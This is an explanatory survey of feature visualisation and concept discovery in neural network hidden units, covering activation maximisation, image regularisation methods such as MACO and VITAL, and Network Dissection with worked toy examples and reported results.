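# Feature visualisation and concept discovery in the hidden units of neural networks

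## Hidden units and what it means for one to learn a concept

Feature visualisation and concept discovery are methods for finding out what the parts inside an artificial neural network respond to. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with known answers on many examples and adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The people who build the network choose this procedure but not what each part ends up computing, and with millions of weights nobody can simply read it off. In feature visualisation, researchers synthesise an input that makes one chosen part respond strongly. Concept discovery is the wider search for parts, or combinations of parts, that match something a person can name, such as fur or a wheel.

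In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the effort to interpret hidden units to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that parts of a trained network could encode interpretable features of the things it had learned about. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the inside of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Much of the work since has also used images, where anyone can check a proposed concept by eye.

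### From input to prediction

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a greyscale photograph, these are the pixels' brightness values. For a traveller choosing between a bus and a train, they might be two travel times, two fares and the traveller's age. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of simple computing elements, called units, that take the previous layer's outputs as their inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. Despite the name, any program that runs the network can print their values.

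Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers $t_1, \dots, t_M$ by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function $z$:

$a = z(w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \dots + w_M t_M + b)$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation. A common choice for $z$ keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

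A network small enough to work out by hand shows all of this. Its input is a four-pixel image, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is 0.9 and 0.3, and the bottom row is 0.7 and 0.1. The network has two hidden units and no biases, and it predicts whether the light in the image comes from the left or from above.

- Unit A adds the two left pixels and subtracts the two right ones: 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2.
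- Unit B adds the two top pixels and subtracts the two bottom ones: 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.4.
- The score for "left" is 2A − B = 2.0, and the score for "above" is 2B − A = −0.4.
- Softmax gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.67), or about 0.92, for "left" and 0.08 for "above".

The probability a network gives a class can rise because that class's score went up or because another class's score went down. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) synthesised images for whole classes and found that the easiest way to make a class more probable was often to make the alternatives unlikely. They got better images by optimising the scores before softmax.

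In the toy network every unit receives every pixel. This would take far too many weights for photographs, so most of the classic image studies use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer contains filters, each a small grid of weights that the computer slides across the image, calculating one activation at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, in effect a coarse map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same everywhere, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. The next layer's filters run over these channels. VGG-16, a much-studied design, has thirteen convolutional layers, the last with 512 channels, followed by three layers in which every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes the usual progression in such networks, from edges and simple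 textures to more complex textures and patterns, and finally to objects and their parts. Many of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes.

Vision transformers, a newer design, cut an image into square patches. Each layer mixes information between the patches by weighted averaging, with weights that depend on what the patches contain, and then applies the same small network to every patch. The hidden units of that network recur at every patch, much as a filter recurs at every position, so researchers can study them much as they study channels.

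*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, to mean any single number that a network computes from its input, including a weighted combination of many hidden units. This broader definition is useful because some hidden units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and a combination may then be easier to interpret than any one of the units in it.

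### What counts as a concept

In most of these studies, a concept is a property of inputs that people can recognise and name, such as fur or "the train is faster". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes what concepts do and avoids the philosophical dispute over what they are. A concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it does not. It also enables whoever has it to perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, since the same child may add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

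Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a distinct and reusable piece of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might rely on shoelaces, as a person would, or on a fabric texture that is typical of sweaters but that people would ignore. He speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. If he is right, a unit that nobody can name may still reliably detect something useful for prediction, and a search that depends on human inspection or human labels will miss it. Most researchers still look for concepts that people can name.

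### Three claims about one unit

The statement that a hidden unit "has learned snow" can mean at least three things:

1. The unit is active when there is snow in the input, and quiet when there is none.
2. The network uses the unit: its prediction depends on the unit's activation.
3. A person who is told "this unit responds to snow" can predict how active it will be on new inputs.

Writers often slide from one of these to another, although each needs its own evidence.

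Researchers compare a unit's activations with labels to show that it is active when a concept is present. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* for a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Although "airplane" was not one of the training labels, one unit in the last convolutional layer was much more active on airplanes than on other things. A simple threshold on its activation separated the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the remaining classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

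That is good evidence of a match, but it doesn't establish exactly what the unit stands for or whether the rest of the network uses its signal. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of brain cells that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, and correlation alone cannot show which of the three it stands for. The paper also distinguishes between the information a state carries, how useful that information is for a task, how easily later stages could extract it, and the state's actual effect on what happens next. A state can have the first three properties and still have no effect.

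Suppose the toy network had a third unit, C, with the same incoming weights as A but with outgoing weights of zero. C's activation would equal A's on every possible image, so the two units would score the same in every comparison with labels. Setting A to zero cuts the probability of "left" from 0.92 to 0.23, but setting C to zero would not change the output. So no amount of evidence about when a unit is active can establish that the network uses it.

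To test whether a network's output depends on a unit, researchers have to intervene. The standard method is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or another fixed value to see what changes. Bau and colleagues first removed units one at a time to rank them by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts, then removed the top 20 together. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ablation shows that the prediction depends on these units. It is plausible that the prediction depends on them because they signal snow or mountains, but that is a further inference, which rests on the labels given to the units.

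By Freiesleben's definition, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. In 2023, he judged the case that single units meet this standard to be very weak.

Predicting a unit's behaviour is different again. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that an explanation should approximate the function from input to activation, so that people can predict which inputs excite the unit and which do not. Someone who had seen only the images that excite unit A most, with white left halves and black right halves, might well write "bright left side". But an entirely white image also has a bright left side, and A's activation on it is zero, so "left brighter than right" is a better explanation. Neither explanation shows whether the network uses the unit, because both fit the idle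 unit C just as well as A.

The main kinds of evidence correspond roughly to the three claims. One kind is a unit's top examples, which are the inputs from a data set on which the unit is most active.

| Evidence | Bears most directly on | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images and top examples | When the unit is active | How it behaves on less extreme inputs |
| Comparison with labelled data | When the unit is active | Whether the network uses it |
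| Decomposition of a whole layer | When combinations of units are active | Whether the network uses them |
| Relevance propagation | Use, within one prediction | Whether the prediction would change without the unit |
| Ablation and other interventions | Use | What the unit responds to |
| Experiments with people | Whether people can predict the unit | Whether the network uses it |
| Networks with a known answer | Whether a method can be trusted at all | How far the result carries over to other networks |

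Relevance propagation is the hardest of these methods to classify, because it measures how the network uses its units without changing anything in the network. It divides the score of one prediction among the units that produced it. In the toy network, A contributed 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 to the "left" score of 2.0, and B contributed −0.4. In this final layer, each unit's contribution equals the drop in the score when one removes that unit. Deeper in a large network, where non-linear steps lie between a unit and the score, the two can differ, so an ablation is still worth running as a check.

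### Explaining a prediction and explaining a unit

An attribution map is a heat map of how much each input value contributed to one prediction. Passing the toy network's "left" score back to the pixels in proportion to their contributions gives 0.9 and −0.9 for the top row and 2.1 and −0.1 for the bottom row. The bottom-left pixel has a higher value than the brighter pixel above it because the upper pixel also excites unit B, which lowers the "left" score. The map explains the prediction for this one image, but it doesn't show that the network compared left with right and top with bottom. A description of unit A applies to every image but doesn't show whether A mattered for this one.

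Attribution maps show where in an image a network finds its evidence, and examining hidden units can suggest what that evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. For three faces of very different ages, the attribution maps all highlighted the region around the eyes. The researchers then traced the relevance through individual hidden units and looked at example images for each unit. These suggested that the network had relied on large irises and round eyes for a young child, more visible white of the eye for an adult in the late twenties, and heavy wrinkles for someone over sixty. The paper also found that the inputs that activate a unit most are not always the ones on which it is most useful to the model,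 which is another reason to distinguish a unit's activity from its use.

This work on images raises the question of whether relevance propagation, developed to explain predictions in terms of inputs, can also explain hidden units. It also raises the question of whether learned concepts can be found in choice data, meaning records of which option people picked from a fixed set. *Why did you predict that?* (Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2021) suggests using relevance propagation on hidden units for this purpose and sets out how images correspond to choice data. A pixel corresponds to an attribute such as travel time, its brightness to the attribute's value, and the image classes to the available alternatives.

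*Learned Features* points out that nothing technical prevents a researcher from finding the input that most excites a unit in a network trained on tables of data. But the result is a row of numbers, describing for example a slow drive, a cheap train, two cars in the household and a traveller aged 40. People recognise fur in a picture at a glance, but they can't recognise a concept in a row of numbers that way, so anyone who searches choice data for concepts needs another way to decide when they have found one.

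## Images synthesised to excite a unit

A researcher can investigate what excites a hidden unit by searching a data set for the images that activate it most, or by synthesising an image that activates it strongly. Searching is simpler, but many things in photographs tend to appear together. Wheels usually come with road, so the top examples for a wheel unit would also contain a lot of road. A synthesised image should contain the wheel without the road, because the road does not raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* gives this separation of causes from correlates as the main reason to synthesise images. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique, called activation maximisation, in 2009.

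### Following the gradient

Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

1. Start from an image of random noise, $x$.
2. Run the network on it and read off the unit's activation, $a(x)$.
3. Calculate the gradient, a list of how fast the activation would rise as each pixel value rises.
4. Change every pixel value by a small multiple $\eta$ of its entry in that list: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial a/\partial x$.
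5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Most versions also subtract a penalty, so the aim is to find

$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$

which means the image with the highest value of the expression in brackets. $R(x)$ is a number that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. For a channel, researchers usually add up the activations at all positions. They can also maximise the score of an output class, or the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer, which is the objective behind the well-known DeepDream pictures.

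The simplest case is a linear unit with two inputs, $a = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the search would increase both inputs forever. To prevent this, we can require the input, drawn as an arrow from the origin, to have length 1. At (1, 0) the activation is 3. A step with $\eta$ = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), and shrinking that back to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next round reaches 4.56. The search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This is the highest activation for any input of length 1, because the arrow points in the same direction as the weights. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty, using $R = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\lambda$ = 2.5, gives the same best input.

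For a linear unit, the optimal input is a scaled copy of the weights. Deeper units are harder to maximise because their gradient changes as the image changes and their activation has many local peaks, where any small change to the image lowers the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that gradient ascent searches only for a local peak, and that the user has to choose the step size and the stopping rule. Two runs on the same unit can therefore produce different images.

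### Why the plain search produces noise

Without a penalty, this procedure produces something like coloured static rather than pictures of wheels or fur, yet the unit responds strongly to it. Traces of what the unit detects in photographs may appear after many steps, but the static dominates.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the search shifts each number slightly in the direction that raises the activation, the combined effect can be large even though no single shift is visible. The procedure doesn't favour patterns that occur in photographs over patterns that don't. The same weakness allows adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately computed changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

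The design of convolutional networks also contributes to the static. Many shrink their maps between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Computing the gradient backwards through such a step gives some pixels larger entries than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* names this as an important cause of the static, but does not claim to understand it fully.

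An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Photographs have relatively little energy in the fine patterns, called high frequencies, while the static has a great deal.

### Keeping the image natural

The most direct remedy is a penalty on fine detail. Total variation, a common choice for $R$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges, because edges are fine detail too. Some researchers therefore use a filter that smooths small differences and preserves strong edges.

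A second remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Static that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect when the image moves by a few pixels, but a shape such as a wheel still excites the unit. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, in each of 2,560 steps.

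The same method can be applied in Fourier space, adjusting the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. Rescaling the waves so that broad and fine ones count equally lets a single step change a large shape as easily as a small detail. In principle, this does not change which image is best, but it can change which local peak the search reaches. "Feature Visualization" (2017) reports that the results looked much better and took shape faster, but leaves open whether an ordinary search would have produced the same images given enough time.

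An image generator constrains the search much more strongly. It is a second neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts those numbers to excite the unit. This gives the most photorealistic results but makes it hard to know which details come from the network under study. If a generator always draws ears on dogs, ears will appear whether or not the unit responds to them.

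The methods without a generator worked on networks such as VGG-16 but failed on deeper ones, no matter how many random transformations researchers added. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced the failure to fine, high-frequency patterns in the images. They synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and found that these had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They had not seen this excess with older networks.

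Their remedy, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude (its strength) at the average over natural photographs and lets the search change only its phase (where its crests lie). Static cannot build up, because the energy in the fine waves is fixed. MACO fixes magnitude rather than phase because, in experiments on human vision, people recognised objects mainly by phase. The method needs no $\lambda$, optimises half as many numbers, and uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

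Fel and colleagues tested the method on 500 classes by showing its images to six classifiers other than the one used to produce them. For images made from the network ResNetV2, the other classifiers recognised the intended class 82–97% of the time, compared with 20–64% for the earlier Fourier method. FID, a standard measure of the distance between synthetic and real images, improved only from 318 to 313 for the same network, so the images were not much more realistic overall.

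The researchers also found that, on another network, removing the cropping and the noise raised the images' class score from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less natural on both measures of realism. They warn that any method that keeps images natural may hide a pattern that the network relies on but that photographs rarely contain.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. It records how many positions in each channel respond weakly and how many strongly to a set of real images, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have the same distribution. This discourages the repeated dog eyes that spoil many older images, because they would give the eye channel more strong responses than real photographs do.

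VITAL's reference images for an output class are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that excite it most, but these patches can also contain things the unit doesn't respond to. For example, channels that respond to grass are active in many photographs of birds, so matching activations without weighting them could put grass into the image for a beak unit. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, which it calculates by relevance propagation.

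To compare methods, Görgün and colleagues synthesised images for ImageNet classes from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They then recorded how often ResNet-50 and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, each recognised the intended class. The table includes DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images but works only for classes.

| Method | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
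|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

CLIP recognised the VITAL images almost as often as photographs. Some of that success must come from the reference photographs, which show the class. The table also covers only output classes, where the right answer is known. An image synthesised for a hidden unit could be just as clear and still be misleading. VITAL takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit, compared with 23–28 seconds for MACO.

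MACO's score here is hard to reconcile with the tests in the paper that introduced the method, in which other networks recognised most of MACO's images. The two studies used different networks and settings, and scores of this kind evidently depend a lot on both.

The results also depend on what the image is meant to excite. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took the six units that contributed most to a prediction and used MACO to synthesise an image that excited all six. ResNet-50 gave this image the same class as the original photograph 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. They then added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, and synthesised images for its entries. The match rate rose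 to 99% for the transformer but fell to 83% for ResNet-50. The image search had therefore worked well enough in the transformer, but its single units had been poor targets. *SALVE* (2025) also synthesises images for the entries of a sparse autoencoder, using total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations.

A paper from May 2026 objects to the idea of a single best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the peak of $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ can be a freak, quite unlike the images that normally excite the unit. They look for a whole collection of images that excites the unit to a required average level and otherwise differs as little as possible from natural images. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution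 is from another. The solution has a simple form:

$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images, $q(x)$ is its probability in the new collection, and $\beta$ rises with the required activation. Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Plain ones make up 90% and have activation 0, furry ones make up almost 10% and have activation 3, and one in a million is a strange pattern with activation 10. Activation maximisation picks the strange pattern. With $\beta$ = 1, the formula raises the furry images to 69% of the collection and keeps the strange pattern below 1%.

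The researchers draw images from this collection with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step they nudge the picture towards a higher activation. They tested this on 100 dictionary entries from DINOv3, a recent image model, and tuned the competing methods to reach similar activations, which most earlier comparisons did not do. The new method scored 0.58 against MACO's 0.42 on one automatic measure of image quality, and 6.8 against 4.5 on a second. A rival that also uses a diffusion model did about as well on the second measure. Four human raters also found the new method's images clearer.

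None of these scores measures whether the images represent the entry correctly. Like earlier generators, the diffusion model may favour plausible-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It is also slower and needs more memory than MACO.

### From edges to objects

The best-known finding of activation maximisation is that units in deeper layers respond to more complex features. *Feature Visualization* presents images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2014. The images progress from edges in the early layers, through textures and patterns, to parts of objects and whole objects in the later ones. Each layer builds on the one before and takes in a larger area of the picture.

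*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) studied the same network without picking out single units. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through it and recorded all the activations of one layer at one random position in each. They arranged the million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together, then divided the map into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. They then synthesised an image for each average. The resulting atlas shows the combinations of activations that occur in practice.

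In an early layer, the atlas shows textures and simple patterns. In a middle layer it shows eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and near the end its regions correspond closely to the output classes. Sand and water appear separately in the middle layer, where both support the class "sandbar", and are merged into one image in a later layer. The atlas also helped explain a mistake: adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark". An atlas shows only the activations that the sampled photographs produce, so it misses any combination that none of them produces. The smooth paths on the map, such as the one from water through beach to rocky cliffs, may also be partly a result of the flattening.

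Vision transformers were harder to visualise. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) first tried the keys, queries and values, the numbers that control how a layer mixes information between patches, but got static. The hidden units of the small network that each layer applies to every patch gave readable images across 38 models. In the model they studied most, a patch is represented by 768 values in most places but by 3,072 inside that small network. The researchers suggest that each of the 768 values has to represent many concepts, while the larger number leaves room to keep concepts separate. This is consistent with Yamauchi and colleagues' later failure with a transformer's feature vector.

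The readable images followed the familiar order, from textures through parts to objects. This order is less expected in a transformer than in a convolutional network, since a transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labelled units without synthesising images, similarly found mostly colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones. Ghiasi and colleagues also found units in CLIP that responded to more than visible objects, including one whose synthetic image and top examples all related to death.

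A similar order appears in a transformer that applies a single layer twelve times, where it can't be due to different weights in each layer. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) describe this model in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*. It classifies 77.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 78.9% for an ordinary transformer of the same width. The researchers synthesised images for three units at each of the twelve steps. The images showed simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones. Three units judged by eye are slim evidence, but the results suggest that what excites a unit depends on the processing that comes before it as well as on its own weights.

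### Several facets of one unit

A single synthetic image can give too narrow an idea of a unit. To show more variety, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, collected images that belonged to a class or strongly excited a hidden unit, and grouped them by how similarly the network responded to them. They then started a search from the average of the 15 most central images in each group. For the output unit "grocery store", this gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the shop front from the car park. A search from random noise tends to mix such things in one picture.

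Hidden units also have facets. Nguyen and colleagues found no noticeable differences between a unit's facets in the first two layers of a network much like AlexNet. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects in deeper layers, and eventually in the type of image, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches.

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For one GoogLeNet unit, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had curves that bent the other way, so the paper concludes that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The top examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. However, rewarding difference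 can add irrelevant details to an image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for varied images that keep a unit active without using gradients, so it can be used where gradients cannot be calculated.

Another GoogLeNet unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. A shop front and a row of apples are both aspects of a grocery store, but no everyday concept covers both cats and cars. The unit is polysemantic, and better synthesised images would not make it easier to name.

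### Stronger than any photograph

Synthetic images often excite a unit more than any real image does, because real photographs are a tiny part of the space that the search covers. If every input in the data set were close to (0.96, 0.28), the earlier linear unit with weights (3, 4) would reach an activation of about 4 on its top examples. The search can find (0.6, 0.8), which is unlike anything in the data and gives an activation of 5.

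In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (May 2026), Bladon and Bent synthesised greyscale images to excite predicted responses in seven brain regions, rather than hidden units. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that uses the internal activations of a video model to predict activity across the human cortex, as a brain scanner would measure it. For each region, they maximised its predicted activity minus the average predicted activity everywhere else.

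One region was the fusiform face area, which in people responds more to faces than to other objects. The synthetic image with the highest activation there reached 0.339, on a scale where 0 is the model's average. That was about four times the activation for a photograph of a face, which reached 0.080. A line drawing reached 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The comparison used only one photograph, and nobody showed the images to people in a scanner. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which used a different model, reports influencing measured brain responses with images of this kind.

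The images from TRIBE v2 also matched much of what neuroscientists know about these regions. Across four successive areas of the visual cortex, the images progressed from small edges to larger, more organised curves, much like the progression in image classifiers. Those for a region that responds to motion showed streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph, although the search could produce only still pictures. The match was less clear for the region that responds to places, whose images contained straight parallel lines that Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes or buildings.

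The images with the highest activation were not always the clearest. Allowing the search to use colour raised the predicted response of the face area slightly, to 0.343, but added tinted static over the face. Among the greyscale images, the one that most resembled a face did not have the highest activation. Bladon and Bent recommend running the search several times and choosing a representative image by eye. This gives more readable pictures but favours whatever the person choosing expected to see.

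## Matching units to labelled images and written descriptions

Naming a unit from a synthetic image depends on the viewer's judgement. If the photographs in a data set already have labels, a computer can count how often the activity of each unit in a network coincides with a label.

### Top examples

The simplest way to compare a unit with real images doesn't need labels. A researcher runs a data set through the network, sorts the photographs by the unit's activation and looks at the first ten or twenty. A channel has an activation at every position, so researchers usually sort by its maximum or average and highlight the region where it is most active. Top examples are real photographs, so they have none of the static or invented details of synthetic images. But they contain things the unit doesn't respond to, such as the road under a wheel when the unit detects wheels, and they depend on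 the data set.

A bigger problem is that the top examples cover so little of the unit's behaviour. Fifteen top examples out of 50,000 photographs are 0.03% of the data. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets and a data set of six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The top three examples are the dogs and the cat. Someone who saw only those might well label the unit "animal", and could not know that it ignores bears. Top examples also miss anything that activates a unit only moderately.

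### Network Dissection

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison. They merged five labelled image collections into one data set, Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), with 1,197 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

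Network Dissection tests how well each channel picks out each concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and count the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both.

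The result is the overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU):

$\mathrm{IoU} = \dfrac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$

Here $M(x)$ is the set of active pixels in image $x$, and $L(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. Suppose a channel is active on 200 pixels, 300 pixels have the label "snow", and 100 are in both groups. Then 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels are in at least one group, and the score is 100/400 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1.

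Zhou and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is lenient. With the same 200 active and 300 labelled pixels, an overlap of 20 gives 20/480, or 0.042, so the channel would count as a snow detector even though 90% of its active pixels are not on snow. However, the fixed threshold of 0.5% also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a channel active only on that concept can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1. Other score cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks much the same.

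The activation threshold affects the labels. At 0.5%, one channel matched paintings and another matched horses. At a lower threshold, which counted more pixels as active, the best match for both was the colour brown.

### What the units matched

To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues showed people fifteen top examples for a channel and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The phrase came either from Network Dissection or from people who had looked at the same kind of patches. The counts below cover the channels in AlexNet's five convolutional layers that people found interpretable, and leave out the less common matches to materials and parts.

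| Layer | Interpretable channels | Colour | Texture | Object | Scene | Votes for human phrase | Votes for automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 15 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 14 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 21 | 91% | 71% |

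The shift from colours and textures to objects also appears in synthetic images. Raters found the automatic labels much less convincing than human phrases in the early layers, but the gap was smaller in the last. The raters saw only top examples, so their votes can't be used to tell whether a label is too broad.

To compare networks, the researchers counted the distinct concepts that had a detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours networks with many channels, and when the researchers divided it by the number of channels, VGG came first. Tripling the last layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels hardly changed its accuracy but produced many more distinct detectors, while widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few.

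The training task made a large difference too. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than those trained to recognise single objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained on unlabelled images, for example by putting shuffled pieces back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input never contained colour.

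A unit's label can also change during training. Two channels in AlexNet first matched roads and later matched cars and planes. In an object classifier retrained to recognise scenes, a channel for white dogs became one for waterfalls, although 139 of the 256 channels in its layer kept their concepts.

### Mixing the units

A layer as a whole might contain information about snow and dogs, so that any weighted combination of its units would match some concept as well as a single unit does. Zhou and colleagues tested this possibility by rotating a layer, which means replacing its units with weighted combinations of them in a way that the next layer can exactly undo.

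The toy network from the first section shows why this leaves the output unchanged. Its units had activations A = 1.2 and B = 0.4, and the score for "left" was 2A − B = 2.0. If we replace these units with P = (A + B)/√2 = 1.13 and Q = (A − B)/√2 = 0.57, the next layer can calculate (P + 3Q)/√2, which is again 2.0 and equals 2A − B for every other image too. P compares the top-left pixel with the bottom-right one, and Q compares the bottom-left with the top-right, but we cannot tell from the predictions whether the network has these units or the original ones.

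In the toy network both pairs are easy to describe. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, a random rotation of the 256 channels reduced the number of distinct detectors by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Retraining the layers above gave an accuracy of 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated channels were therefore about as useful for classifying scenes, but far fewer of them matched a concept.

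The experiment is good evidence that training tends to align single units with nameable concepts, and that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. But it compares units only with random mixtures. A carefully chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit, which is the idea behind concept directions. The rotated layer also showed again that top examples can mislead, since some mixtures, including one for heads, had very consistent top examples but overlapped less with the label over the whole data set.

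### Combinations of labels

A unit that responds to several things will match none of their labels well. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore combines labels with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the data set in the snow example also has 100 pixels labelled "ice", separate from the snow, and the channel is active on 80 of them. The formula "snow OR ice" covers 400 pixels, of which 180 are active, so the score rises from 0.25 to 180/420, or 0.43.

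There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends each by one label. For 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The longest formula for that channel included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, and it scored 0.17. The channel evidently responded to sports fields in general.

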